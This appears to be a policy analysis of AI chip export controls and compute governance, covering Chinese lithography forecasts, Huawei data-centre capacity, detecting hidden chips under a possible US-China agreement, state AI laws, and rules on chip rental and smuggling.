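Low and colleagues, writing for the AI Futures Project and The Substrate, forecast when Chinese machines will be in large-scale commercial use, which is much harder than making a prototype that works. They chose two milestones: immersion DUV machines that can make 7-nanometre chips, and EUV machines that can make 5-nanometre chips. (Manufacturers name generations of chips in nanometres, and a smaller number means denser circuits.)

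They used ASML's history in two ways. One was to measure how long the world industry took to develop a technology and add that to the date when China started. The first experimental DUV machine dates from 1988 and TSMC's 7-nanometre production from 2018, a gap of 30 years. China's leading lithography company at the time, SMEE, began in 2002, which gives 2032. The other was to match China's best machine to an old ASML model. The start-up Yuliangsheng had a prototype in 2025 that resembled ASML's machines of 2007. ASML needed another eight years to produce a machine capable of 7 nanometres, which gives 2033. Other choices of starting and finishing dates produced these ranges:

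| Milestone | From the industry's history | From matching machines |
|---|---|---|
| 7-nanometre immersion DUV | 2032–2038 | 2033–2036 |
| 5-nanometre EUV | 2038–2044 | 2037–2039 |

The authors start from estimates of the mid-2030s for DUV and the late 2030s for EUV. They base these dates on ASML's history alone and list reasons to adjust them in both directions. China knows which approaches worked for ASML, has hired some of its former employees and can take imported machines apart. But China's suppliers of lenses, lasers and chemicals are less experienced, and its chipmakers prefer ASML's machines wherever they can get them. AI could also speed up the research, though the authors are very uncertain by how much. That possible speedup can't be estimated from ASML's history, and it is perhaps the best reason to think the dates are too late.

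Dylan Patel of SemiAnalysis expects faster progress. In March 2026 he predicted that China would have entirely domestic DUV machines and "pre-commercial" EUV machines by 2030. His EUV forecast is compatible with the later one from Low and colleagues, who point out that ASML had machines that could count as pre-commercial from 2006 until 2019. Analysts at the bank UBS disagree with Low and colleagues mainly about DUV. According to TrendForce's *China’s DUV Could Reach High-Volume Production in 2–5 Years* (2026), the UBS analysts expect China to produce immersion DUV machines in high volume between about 2028 and 2031, but think EUV machines are unlikely within a decade. Part of this disagreement may come from using different milestones, because a factory could have plenty of Chinese machines before it can use them to make 7-nanometre chips profitably.

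In July 2026, the Straits Times' *China starts production of home-grown immersion deep ultraviolet chipmaking tools, source says* carried a Reuters report, based on one unnamed source, that the state-owned company Shanghai Aishengna had begun making immersion DUV machines. It planned about five for 2026 and 20 for 2027. ASML deploys roughly 130 immersion machines in a typical year, according to Tom's Hardware's *Chinese chipmaking tool roadmaps examined*, which also reports that the first Chinese machines will go to chipmakers for testing rather than volume production. Some critical parts still come from Japan, according to TrendForce's *China Reportedly Mass-Produces Immersion DUV Tools* (2026), so another government could interrupt the supply.

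This news is weaker evidence against the mid-2030s forecast than it may seem, because Aishengna absorbed Yuliangsheng's engineers, and Low and colleagues had already accounted for Yuliangsheng's prototype and its plan for mass production as early as 2027. They advise readers to ignore announcements and watch whether chipmakers use the machines on real wafers. If SMIC were making 7-nanometre chips in quantity with the machines by 2028, the forecast would be wrong by several years.

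EUV is much further off. In October, the Shanghai start-up Langdao Silex presented a 15-watt light source (Li 2026, *China's 90%-localized EUV light source debuts at 15W*), whereas ASML's production machines run at roughly 600 watts. The company promises commercial use in three to five years, but experts doubt China can develop a viable machine within a decade (Jo 2026, *China talks up EUV progress, but gap with ASML remains wide*). The government wants its own EUV prototype in Shenzhen to produce chips by 2028, but the machine had not exposed a wafer by August 2026.

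For now, Chinese DUV machines matter mostly as a backup in case SMIC can no longer get its ASML machines serviced. The MATCH Act, a bill that members of Congress introduced in April 2026, would ban foreign companies from servicing them. The controls also push Chinese factories towards domestic suppliers. Tom's Hardware reports that Chinese equipment made up 35% of what the country's chip factories bought in 2025, up from about 10% three years earlier, though the figure for lithography was only 18%. Controls on equipment that China can soon replace may therefore delay it only briefly and leave it with a stronger industry, but controls on lithography can last.

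### What one data centre can train

Less than 4% of Nvidia's output is still a lot of compute for a single project. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026) describes a Huawei data centre in Inner Mongolia with an estimated 81,000 H100-equivalents, which cost about $6.4 billion. Epoch AI tracked its growth in satellite images, using signs such as blurred cooling fans to tell which buildings were running. Capacity doubled between May and August 2026, when a third building came into use, and Epoch AI projects 141,000 H100-equivalents by early 2028.

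Suppose that each H100-equivalent can perform 10^15 operations a second, close to the H100's rated speed for the number format common in training, and that a training run uses 40% of that. Over 100 days, or 8.64 million seconds, the site could perform

81,000 × 10^15 × 0.4 × 8.64 × 10^6 ≈ 2.8 × 10^26 operations.

That total is more than half the size of Grok 4's training run, the largest known. The site would match that run in about six months and could repeat the training of DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp in a day and a half. The total is also about what the state under export controls had in the earlier example, so China would wait about 1.1 years for the same capability at g = 3, or five months at g = 16.

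The assumptions are generous. A run of this size would have to connect chips in three buildings, and the newest building alone could supply only half the compute. Blablová and Rahman noted in 2025 that Huawei's published training runs had used only several thousand chips, that large Ascend clusters had a poor record of keeping their chips busy, and that dozens of Chinese developers were sharing the available compute. If the site ran at 20% utilization instead of 40%, the same run would take 200 days. If the state kept to 100 days, its wait would grow by seven or eight months at g = 3 and by three months at g = 16. A state can fix the sharing problem more easily than a firm can, because a government can order companies to give up their chips for one project.

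China could probably build a site like Horinger without imported logic dies or memory, although Horinger itself may depend on them. Epoch AI thinks the site uses Ascend 910B and 910C chips, and a teardown of the 910C found logic dies from TSMC and memory from South Korea. Controls that stop such imports can't remove chips that Huawei has already installed. Epoch AI expects Huawei to make 240,000 chips with Chinese HBM in 2026, equivalent to roughly 120,000 H100s. That is about half a percent of Nvidia's output, but one and a half times Horinger's computing power. The million H100-equivalents projected for 2028 would be enough for twelve such sites.

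For a fixed capability that takes around 10^27 operations to train, controls delay China by perhaps one or two years if it catches up slowly, and by well under a year if it catches up quickly. The delay would be longer if China were also slow to learn new methods, but if it stole the weights, it wouldn't need to do the training. China may already be able to reach a capability that first appears in a much smaller training run.

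### What parity in total compute is for

A government with a frontier target cares both whether China can train a particular model and how many copies it can run at once. If each copy of a large model occupies 64 H100-equivalents, Huawei's 2026 output could run nearly 14,000 copies at once, and Nvidia's about 360,000.

That comparison probably overstates the gap, because the speed of a running model often depends more on how fast the memory delivers data than on how fast the chip calculates. Counting only chips with Chinese HBM, Epoch AI puts the total memory bandwidth of Huawei's output at 1.4% of Nvidia's in 2026 and 3.2% in 2028, about three times Huawei's share of computing speed.

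A country with 25 times as many chips can also test more research ideas, or test them at a larger scale. If AI models do much of the research, a country needs chips to run both the models and their experiments. A state that can match last year's model may therefore still fall behind in developing the next one.

Some military uses need little compute, so a state could run a model that guides a drone or plans one cyberattack soon after its rival could. Total compute matters more for work with no obvious limit, such as searching all of an enemy's software for flaws or analysing surveillance from a whole region. The side with more chips can search and analyse more in the same time, and repair its own software faster.

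China could make up for part of its disadvantage by concentrating its chips on one project. American compute is spread across competing companies, so a national lead of 25 to 1 doesn't give any one American laboratory 25 times as much as a Chinese national project would have. If China could use all the AI chips Huawei makes in 2026 for one training run, the same calculation would give about 3 × 10^27 operations, six times Grok 4's total. In practice, half of those chips have memory too slow for the job, and Huawei has never shown that it can train a model on anything like that number. Concentration would help China much less with running many copies of a model, because that depends on the country's total compute.

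The window for a frontier target should therefore stay open at least until 2030, and into the later 2030s if China needs domestic EUV machines to match Nvidia's chips. It could close sooner if stacked dies work better than expected, if AI speeds up work on lithography, or if the US government relaxes its rules, as it began to do for the H200 in January 2026. Chinese firms also buy, rent and smuggle foreign chips, and China could hide some of its compute, so counting only Huawei's output underestimates what is available to the state.

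### States without a chip industry

Few other states could follow China's path. A country that supplies an essential part of the production chain, as South Korea does with memory in Lee's account, can bargain for access to the rest, but most countries have nothing comparable to offer.

Money doesn't solve the problem either. Horinger cost less than Anthropic's computing and infrastructure for a single quarter. Many governments could afford that once, but few could match a large AI company's spending year after year, and none of them can buy the best chips without the supplier's permission. A state in this position can't raise B by itself, so controls can keep it from the frontier for as long as the supplying countries agree on them. Like a firm of similar means, it may still get a fixed capability when training requires little enough compute for the chips it has, or when someone releases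 a finished model.

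## Could a state hide enough chips to escape an agreement?

If the United States and China agreed to limit their own AI development, cutting off chip supplies would no longer be enough, because each already owns a great many chips. Each would want to know that the other wasn't secretly using some of them to break the agreement. The window for compute controls would close when a state could hide enough chips for a forbidden training run. When that happens would depend on the size of the smallest run the agreement forbids and the size of the smallest site the other side can find.

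### The regime Barnett assumes

In *The Closing Window*, Barnett (2026) asks whether governments could still stop frontier development if they later decided to. Barnett assumes an agreement under which states ban training runs above a set amount of compute and move all large clusters of AI chips into monitored data centres. They track newly made chips so that only those data centres receive them. They also restrict research that would let developers train dangerous models with less compute or across many small sites. Each state applies the rules at home and lets its rivals check that it complies. People may keep using existing models.

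*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) would ban training runs above 10^24 operations and require approval and monitoring for runs between 10^22 and 10^24. It follows an earlier draft treaty by Barnett and other MIRI researchers. The ban would have ruled out DeepSeek-R1, which took about 4 × 10^24 operations. The MIRI team set the threshold this low because nobody knows how much compute a dangerous model would need. The agreement would also prohibit anyone from keeping more than 16 H100-equivalents, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, outside a monitored site.

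Barnett lists the developments that could defeat such a regime and judges how hard each would be to undo. These are the technical ones:

| What goes wrong | Can governments undo it? |
|---|---|
| They can't find the chips that already exist | With difficulty |
| They can't track newly made chips | With difficulty |
| Someone defeats the monitoring of known chips | Yes |
| Developers learn to train across many small sites | With difficulty |
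| Restrictions on research fail | With difficulty |
| Better algorithms cut the compute a dangerous model needs | Almost impossible |
| A new approach to AI, or longer inference, makes training caps irrelevant | Almost impossible |
| Someone trains or releases a catastrophically dangerous model | Almost impossible |

If monitoring is defeated, states can still fall back on switching the chips off and letting a rival's inspectors confirm it. This is crude, and they lose the income from running existing models. They have no similar fallback once a dangerous model exists, because nobody knows how to prove to another government that every copy of its weights is gone. States would then have to watch inference as well as training, including on clusters of only a few chips.

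Several of these failures make the others worse. Hidden chips, for example, matter more as algorithms improve.

### How large a secret site has to be

At 10^15 operations a second and 40% use, as before, one chip performs about 1.26 × 10^22 operations in a year, so a run of C operations needs

N = C / (1.26 × 10^22) chips.

A run of 10^26 operations takes about 8,000 H100s. If training becomes sixteen times as efficient, reaching the same capability takes about 500. *Detection of dark compute via grid-side power monitoring* (Parshall, 2026) estimates that an H100 and its share of the server draw about 1 kilowatt, or 1.6 kilowatts with cooling.

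| Training run | Chips needed for one year | Power, without and with cooling |
|---|---|---|
| 10^27 operations | 80,000 | 80–130 megawatts |
| 10^26 operations | 8,000 | 8–13 megawatts |
| The same capability after a sixteenfold gain | 500 | 0.5–0.8 megawatts |
| 10^24 operations, MIRI's cap | 80 | 0.08–0.13 megawatts |

A state willing to wait could use fewer chips for longer, but a run that starts later with better chips and methods overtakes a very long one. Parshall puts the longest run worth starting at one divided by the combined yearly growth rates of hardware, algorithms and spending. Under a regime like MIRI's, that comes to about two years, which would halve the number of chips in the table.

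The sixteenfold gain would take two and a half years at a catch-up rate of 3 and one year at a rate of 16. Restrictions on research are meant to slow this down. Parshall assumes that algorithms would improve by 50% a year under them, at which rate the gain would take almost seven years. The treaty's limit on research, its least familiar provision, therefore greatly affects how long inspectors can find violations.

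### Counting the chips

Inspectors would begin with the factories. Barnett thinks new chips are considerably easier to track than old ones, because so few factories can make them. An agreement with China would have to cover SMIC's and CXMT's factories too. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) proposes halting production at any factory that inspectors can't track. It argues that a secret chip factory would be larger and easier to find than the secret data centre it supplied.

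Sales records are the best evidence for chips already sold. Koopmanschap and Barten report that Epoch AI traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the company that owns them. It attributed 1.1 million of the other 4.5 million to China without naming an owner. Koopmanschap and Barten think investigators could trace many of the remaining chips, leaving perhaps a million unaccounted for. Smuggled chips are the hardest to trace because they leave no formal records. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents had been smuggled into China by the end of 2025.

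It is also possible to know who owns a chip without knowing where it is. Epoch AI's catalogue of large data centres accounts for only 15% of the 20.2 million, although it wasn't meant to cover smaller sites.

The AI Futures Project is more optimistic. In its Plan A, the United States and China agree in 2029 to avoid a race to superintelligence and open their data centres to each other's inspectors. *Introducing Plan A* estimates that the two governments could track down 98.5% of existing chips. But the remaining 1.5% of 20.2 million chips would be about 300,000. If each performed like an H100, they could complete 38 runs of 10^26 operations in a year.

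The same percentage of the world's compute also amounts to more chips every year. Inspectors therefore have to account for a growing share of the total to rule out a hidden stock of a given size, as a co-author of the plan points out in *five counterintuitive insights from plan a*.

### Seeing a site from outside

Satellites can find a large data centre mainly by its cooling equipment. Koopmanschap and Barten explain that a site with 10,000 H100-equivalents gives off about 10 megawatts of heat and needs tall cooling towers or large water-cooled chillers. The chips fit into a building of about 2,000 square metres, where a cooling tower would stand out because only 3% of American commercial buildings up to nine times that size have one. A site with 1,000 H100-equivalents can use the same air-cooled chillers as a hospital or supermarket. A site with 100 fits into a 12-metre container that looks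 ordinary from outside.

In a small test, a program Joshua Clymer built to recognise data centres in satellite images found every one above 10 megawatts in the sample but missed all four below. The sample had too few small sites to show exactly where detection fails. Infrared images help because a working data centre stays at nearly the same temperature all day. But Scher and Thiergart warn in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) that satellites are unlikely to distinguish AI data centres from other kinds, so somebody has to check each site they find.

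The 8,000-chip site is therefore at the limit of what satellites reliably detect, and the 500-chip site is far below it. A capability that takes 10^27 operations initially requires 80,000 chips, and an eightfold gain in efficiency reduces that to 10,000, near the limit. This gain takes about five years if algorithms improve by 50% a year, 1.9 years if they improve threefold a year, and nine months if they improve 16-fold a year. These are roughly how long satellites could reliably detect an undisguised site.

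Electricity data could reveal much smaller sites. Parshall calculates that 16 H100s with cooling draw about 26 kilowatts day and night, as much as twenty American households. Few buildings have such a steady load. In one sample of 796 buildings that averaged at least 50 kilowatts, only six typically had an average load above 90% of their peak. An electricity company can look for this pattern at the customer's meter or on the local line that feeds it.

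Utilities have found hidden loads this way before. By the early 2010s, cannabis growers in British Columbia were stealing about 850 gigawatt-hours of electricity a year, at up to 4,000 sites that Parshall estimates used 20 to 40 kilowatts each. The utility, BC Hydro, compared the power leaving its substations with the power recorded on customers' meters, and eventually cut the theft by more than 80%. Parshall thinks that in many scenarios a search for hidden chips would require about as many visits as American workplace-safety inspectors make, roughly 30,000 a year.

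Koopmanschap and Barten are much less hopeful about finding small sites, since millions of ordinary businesses use around 100 kilowatts. Part of the disagreement comes from who is hiding the chips. Parshall is mainly concerned with a private organisation in a country whose government wants to find it. A government hiding its own data centre can also control the electricity company and its records. Unlike satellite monitoring, which needs no permission, grid data would help against a state only if foreign inspectors could collect it themselves or check it independently.

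### Inspectors, staff and spies

Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, divide the work in two. Inspectors have to confirm that declared compute is doing what its owner says, and that nobody is using undeclared compute. The report proposes six largely independent sources of evidence:

- security features inside the chips
- devices that intercept the data passing between chips
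- sensors that measure power use and similar signals
- whistleblower programmes
- interviews with staff
- national intelligence

The first three could eventually give precise evidence, but engineers have yet to build or stress-test many of the necessary technologies. The last three could start with little preparation, though their effectiveness is uncertain. A whistleblower programme depends on how many people know about a violation and how loyal they are, and interviews depend on how well those people lie. A site with fewer chips employs fewer people, which makes it less likely that one of them will talk. Baker and colleagues consider only projects that use thousands of chips for several months, which includes the 8,000-chip site but not the 500-chip one.

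Researchers may be harder to hide than chips. Barnett notes that relatively few people can now advance frontier AI, so a government might struggle to recruit them for a secret project without anyone noticing. This safeguard would weaken once AI systems could do the research.

Inspectors would also have to search declared sites, because an owner could keep unreported chips there. Baker's *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (2023) suggests checking a building against the design its owner has declared, as nuclear inspectors do.

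Some tools for monitoring and enforcing an agreement are readier than others. In *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (2025), Barnett, Scher and Abecassis give their highest readiness grade to tracking chip shipments, inspecting data centres, espionage and whistleblowing. They give their lowest to chips that report their own location and hardware that enforces limits on use. Harack and colleagues, in *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025), think states could verify rules on data-centre AI within a few years with a serious effort. A treaty signed before then would have to rely mostly on shipment records, inspectors, spies and whistleblowers.

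### How much could stay hidden?

Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that states could find most undisguised sites of 10,000 H100-equivalents or more. They can't rule out that a state could disguise a site of between 10,000 and 100,000, though they think hiding one near the upper end would be difficult. They took the 10,000 figure from a single analysis of public data, and intelligence agencies may be able to do better.

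The AI Futures Project estimates with 80% confidence that if China began diverting chips a year before the agreement, it could covertly acquire a total of 0.1 to 1.4% of the world's AI compute without giving the United States unambiguous evidence. A comment under *Plan A*, the project's list of open research questions, quotes this estimate and gives the median as 1.5 million H100-equivalents, more than Huawei's entire output in 2026. The project replied that this figure doesn't yet account for the chance of detection.

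*Five counterintuitive insights from plan a*, written by one of the plan's co-authors, puts the risk of a covert project overtaking the agreement, or coming close enough to force the other side to respond, at around 20%. Another member of the team puts the chance that the agreement breaks down or seriously degrades within ten years at about 50%. Both figures are judgements about an untested scenario, but they suggest that even a perfect search for hidden chips would not remove the larger risk.

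A hidden programme of that size could easily repeat a training run of 10^26 operations. Overtaking the frontier is harder. The project's best guess is that a tenfold cut in research compute would slow AI-driven progress about sixfold. But if an agreement freezes the frontier, even a slow covert programme has a fixed target to reach.

### Detection has to come in time

A government that discovers a secret project needs enough time to respond before the project succeeds. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models two countries, one starting six months behind the other. If the leader stops, the follower needs 12 months of secret work to catch up. It would need longer if it relied only on its own research, but it also learns from the leader, though less as the gap closes.

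In Gan's model, both countries keep building data centres during the pause, and compute doubles every six months. A secret project therefore moves faster the later it begins. One that began after two years of pause would catch up in 5.7 months instead of 12, even though neither country's AI had improved. Deterring cheating takes more monitoring when there is less time to respond. In Gan's example, monitoring costs more than the agreement is worth to the two countries once catch-up time falls below 6.9 months, which happens in month 19. Halving the cost of monitoring delays that point to month 32, while doubling it makes the agreement unworkable from the start.

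Gan's inputs are illustrative, so the exact number of months matters little, but the five-year pause in Plan A would last much longer than either limit. Slower growth in compute would help, and two of the eight proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten reviewed would cap chip production. Plan A's co-author prefers to keep building chips during a slowdown, because inspectors can guard chips, whereas new algorithms would leak to covert projects. That argument is strongest if inspectors can find nearly all the chips.

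### START and the talks of 2026

Barnett cites START, the nuclear arms treaty that the United States and the Soviet Union signed in 1991, as a precedent for intrusive inspections. It limited each side to 1,600 deployed missiles and heavy bombers. The two governments exchanged lists of their weapons, admitted inspectors at short notice and let foreign monitors watch the gates of certain missile factories. They did this despite deep mistrust, so hostility between great powers doesn't by itself rule out inspections.

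Chips would be harder to inspect than the missiles and bombers covered by START. Miscounting 1,600 missiles and bombers by 1.5% means an error of 24 weapons, which would hardly upset the balance between the two countries. The same error in counting today's chips would leave enough compute uncounted for dozens of large training runs. START's inspectors also examined military equipment that governments owned, while most AI chips belong to companies and hold their customers' data.

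The treaty took nine years to negotiate, according to *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, from the website of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Missiles were no smaller or harder to count at the end of the talks than at the start. But at a catch-up rate of 3 per year, work that needed the 8,000-chip site at the start would need less than one chip nine years later.

The nuclear test-ban talks of 1963 are a less encouraging precedent. Seismologists couldn't always tell an underground explosion from an earthquake, so the two sides argued about how many inspections to allow each year. The United States wanted seven and the Soviet Union offered three. According to War on the Rocks, both numbers were political judgements about how much uncertainty to accept. The governments never agreed on a number, and the treaty they signed that year left out underground tests, the kind that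 needed inspections. An AI agreement could similarly cover large data centres that satellites can see and leave out the small ones.

The United States and China are not yet negotiating over numbers of chips. After a summit in September 2026, the United States announced a dialogue on AI and a channel for reporting AI incidents, according to Axios' *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions*. When Presidents Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen in November, Trump said they had agreed that some "joint guardrails" were needed but gave no details, as Catherine Thorbecke reported in *The AI arms race has a new front*. According to the Chinese account, AI should always remain under human control. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the leaders had also agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions made with AI, but Voice of America found no such commitment in the written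 statements. None of these reported understandings requires either country to declare its chips or admit inspectors.

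## What do controls deny to firms, and for how long?

Even a large technology company depends on others for its best chips. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* (spring 2026) estimates that Alibaba's chip subsidiary T-Head has sold 470,000 AI chips, equivalent in total to only about 70,500 H100s. A firm that wants more has to buy, rent or smuggle chips, or set up a subsidiary somewhere it can get them. Governments can also seize a firm's assets and arrest its executives. Bloomberg Government's *Chip Security Bill Advances in House After Super Micro Case* (2026) reports that American prosecutors indicted a co-founder of the server maker Super Micro in March 2026 for allegedly diverting Nvidia chips to Chinese buyers.

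The law treats firms differently depending on where they are headquartered. American firms may buy as many chips as they can afford, and the rules only impose duties on them for what they build. For Chinese firms, the rules are meant to prevent them from getting the chips.

### Duties for firms at home

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, applies to developers that have trained a model with more than 10^26 operations, including any later fine-tuning. Developers that also had revenue above $500 million in the previous year have the heaviest duties. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, uses the same two thresholds. The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (November 2026) summarises the duties under both laws. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), Dario Amodei proposed going much further.

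| | Who or what triggers it | Main duties |
|---|---|---|
| SB 53 | Over 10^26 operations and $500 million in revenue | Publish a safety framework, report critical incidents within 15 days |
| RAISE Act | The same | Publish a safety framework, report critical incidents within 72 hours |
| Amodei's proposal | Frontier laboratories, with a wait for any much stronger model | Risk assessments, outside testing, evaluators inside the laboratory, 60 to 90 days before the new model helps build the next |

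Neither state law denies a firm any compute. Only Amodei's proposal would let the government block a risky training run. The fines are small for companies of this size. New York can fine a firm up to $1 million for a first violation, and Anthropic spent that much on computing and infrastructure every 13 minutes in the third quarter of 2026.

President Biden's order used the 10^26 figure in October 2023, before either law. If the compute needed to reach a given capability falls to a third each year, a capability that took 10^26 operations in October 2023 would take about 3 × 10^24 in December 2026. At a catch-up rate of 16-fold a year, it would take about 2 × 10^22. DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp took 3.8 × 10^24 operations, so a developer could train a model of that strength using about 1/26 of the threshold.

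The revenue test has a different gap, because a start-up can raise billions from investors before it has any customers. Magic's efficient training run cost only about $0.5 million. Firms like these may be the first to reach a dangerous capability cheaply, and under it they would owe the state little or nothing.

Lowering the threshold every year would fix this if the aim is to cover models above a fixed level of capability, but the same threshold couldn't also single out the frontier. The largest training runs grow about fivefold a year, so a regulator who cares only about the leading models would have to raise the threshold at that rate to avoid covering more and more ordinary ones.

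SB 53 requires California's Department of Technology to recommend new definitions every year from 2027, but only the legislature can adopt them. If the legislature acted every two years, it would have to divide the compute threshold by 9 each time to keep up with a catch-up rate of 3 per year, or by 256 for a rate of 16. Officials would also need to know how fast the compute needed for the capability that worries them is falling. Much of the evidence for that would come from models below the threshold, which developers don't have to report.

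Distilled models, which developers train on a stronger model's answers, need separate treatment because they take so little compute to train. The version of the RAISE Act that New York's legislature passed in June 2025 set a second, lower threshold for them. A developer that distilled a frontier model would have fallen under the law once its own computing costs passed $5 million.

A regulator could instead test what a model can do. Amodei complains in *Policy on the AI Exponential* that legislation moves far more slowly than AI. In June he called for mandatory tests of four risks, which Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) lists as cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control and automated research. A rule based on such tests wouldn't go out of date as training got cheaper, but someone would have to decide which small developers' models to test. The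 tests are also unfinished. The Institute for Security and Technology's *MARKUP Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) criticises a rival proposal from OpenAI for leaving threshold definitions, measurement methods and assessing institutions largely unspecified.

### Where Chinese firms get their compute

ChinaTalk added up every source it could find, in H100-equivalents:

| Source | Median estimate | 90% range |
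|---|---|---|
| Rented abroad | 1,026,000 | 600,000–1,800,000 |
| Made in China | 904,000 | 560,000–1,100,000 |
| Bought legally from foreign companies | 460,000 | 395,000–570,000 |
| Smuggled | 452,000 | 193,500–1,345,000 |
| Total | 2.8 million | 1.8–4.8 million |

One ChinaTalk estimate puts Chinese companies' total at about 14% of the world's AI compute, less than half of what Google and Meta own between them. A second ChinaTalk estimate, based on the compute Chinese companies would need to train and run their models, came to nearly the same figure. The first estimate comes with a warning that either could be far off.

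Huawei made more than three quarters of the domestic compute, but its customers look abroad partly because its output is limited and its chips are weak. *China's AI Chip Deficit*, McGuire's December 2025 analysis for the Council on Foreign Relations, cites a finding by DeepSeek's researchers that Huawei's Ascend 910C performs 60% as well as an H100.

### Licensed sales

Nvidia has repeatedly designed chips to fit just inside the American limits. After the rules of October 2022 banned the A100, it sold Chinese customers the A800 and H800, which had slower connections between chips but nearly the same computing speed. When the government banned those chips too a year later, Nvidia offered the H20. The H20 has about 15% of the H200's computing speed but high memory bandwidth, so it is much better at running models than at training them. Chinese firms bought about 1.5 million H20s before sales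 stopped in April 2025.

The H200 would be a much bigger concession. The Bureau of Industry and Security, which runs export controls for the Commerce Department, began case-by-case reviews in January 2026 under its *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026). According to Baker McKenzie's *BIS Revises License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities*, the seller has to certify that American customers have enough supply, have the chips tested by a third party in the United States, and check who will use them, including remotely. Introl's *BIS Export Policy Shift* also lists a 25% tariff and a 50% cap on volume.

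ChinaTalk left H200s out of its total because the orders were still unconfirmed. McGuire calculated that if Nvidia sent China three million of them in 2026, they would provide more compute than China's own factories could make until 2028 or 2029. The shipment would also provide almost ten times the compute that ChinaTalk estimates smugglers brought in during 2025. If Alibaba, Tencent, Baidu and ByteDance each put a quarter of the chips into one data centre, each site could perform about 2.6 × 10^27 operations in 100 days, five times the total used to train Grok 4. A licensing decision could therefore close the window for these firms sooner than domestic chipmaking would.

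### Renting chips in other countries

Renting was the largest source of compute because the law barely restricted it. For nearly twenty years, cloud companies had worked on the understanding that selling computing power was not an export, according to Crowell & Moring's *House Passes Remote Access Security Act to Limit Adversaries’ Remote Access* (2026). A Chinese firm that couldn't import an advanced chip could legally use the same chip in Malaysia. The Remote Access Security Act would extend export controls to such remote use. The House passed it 369 to 22 in January 2026, according to Caixin's *U.S. House Passes Bill to Curb China’s Cloud Access to AI Chips* (2026). It was still moving through Congress at the end of July, when Freshfields' *Remote Access or Remote Possibility?* (2026) reviewed it.

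The Commerce Department then acted without waiting for Congress. Under a rule that took effect on 19 November 2026, a supplier needs a licence to send advanced chips to a data centre that it knows will provide "significant" compute to companies headquartered in China, Macau or other countries under an American arms embargo. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) gives the threshold as 12 million units of total processing performance, a measure that combines a chip's speed with the precision of its calculations. Data centres that share work over a network count as one, so an operator can't avoid the threshold by splitting a cluster between buildings. The rule also covers chips that a data centre bought for other customers and later rents to Chinese ones.

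An H100 has a total processing performance of about 15,800, which puts the threshold at roughly 760 H100s. At 40% utilization, they would perform about 10^25 operations in a year. A site below the threshold could still train the equivalent of DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp twice in that time, but it would need more than half a century to repeat Grok 4's run. The rule therefore works reasonably well for keeping firms from the frontier, but it does little to keep a fixed capability from a patient firm. Such a firm could also run its experiments or finished models across several unconnected sites.

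If Chinese firms lost all their rented compute, their total compute would fall by about 36%. By the earlier formula, a firm whose largest training run shrank in proportion would wait an extra five months at g = 3 and two months at g = 16. Firms that do their largest runs abroad would lose more, since many of the newest chips are in South-East Asia. ChinaTalk doubts that Chinese firms can train on these chips at all because of the delay in sending data over long distances. A reader's objection that this delay shouldn't matter much is convincing, because most of the traffic in a training run passes between chips in the same building. The reader thought China's own restrictions on sending user data abroad were a bigger obstacle.

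Most of the rented compute was still available in early December. Data centres that already served Chinese firms have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence. Online shops and social media companies may also keep using chips for recommendation systems (Stan, 2026, *US curbs China’s remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres*). The same chips can often train language models, so somebody will have to check how the companies use them.

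A Chinese company can't avoid the licence requirement by moving its operations abroad, because the requirement also covers its foreign subsidiaries, according to Crowell & Moring's *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D:5 and Macau-Headquartered Entities* (2026). The November rule likewise depends on who the ultimate parent company is, and Johnson (2026), in *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad*, quotes its requirement that suppliers investigate "direct or indirect ownership or control". A supplier may still sell to a front company that it doesn't recognise as one.

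### Smuggling and chip tracking

A single court case can change estimates of smuggling a great deal. ChinaTalk's median estimate for 2025 rose from 240,000 to 312,000 H100-equivalents after the Super Micro case revealed an alleged plot to sell $2.6 billion worth of Nvidia chips to China. Smuggled chips may be less useful in large clusters, because Nvidia won't repair them.

American officials suspect Megaspeed, an apparently ordinary customer in Singapore, of passing Nvidia chips to China. Johnson cites reports of $12 billion in deals between Megaspeed and Nvidia. The November rule therefore also requires licences for advanced chips going to Singapore, Malaysia, Indonesia, Thailand and Brazil, though American companies there are exempt if their suppliers file reports.

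Congress is considering the Chip Security Act, which would require exported chips to have some mechanism for showing whether anyone has diverted them after the sale. The Commerce Department could choose between inspections, statements from the owner and electronic location checks. In a location check, a trusted server sends the chip a message, and the time the chip takes to reply sets a limit on how far away it can be. The Semiconductor Industry Association called such requirements "potentially infeasible", but Representative Bill Foster, a co-sponsor, says that Nvidia's representatives privately told him the company could meet them. Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) reports that the representatives never put this in writing.

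In July, *Chips bills poised for NDAA ride* (Office of Senator Banks, 2026) listed the Chip Security Act as one of three chip bills for inclusion in the annual defence bill. *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026) points out two weaknesses in the version that a House committee passed in March. The bill allows "periodic" inspections, which would give an owner time to move chips before the inspectors arrived, and it gives the Commerce Department up to a year to impose the tracking requirement. If Congress passed that version in December 2026, tracking might not begin until the end of 2027. It would apply to chips exported or transferred from then on, so it wouldn't find those already in China.

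Congress may also pay people to report chip smugglers. The Office of Senator Warner (2026) announced in May that the Senate had passed the Stop Stealing our Chips Act, which would reward whistleblowers, but the House still had to vote on it. Rewards suit the chip trade because many employees, shippers and brokers know about a large sale.

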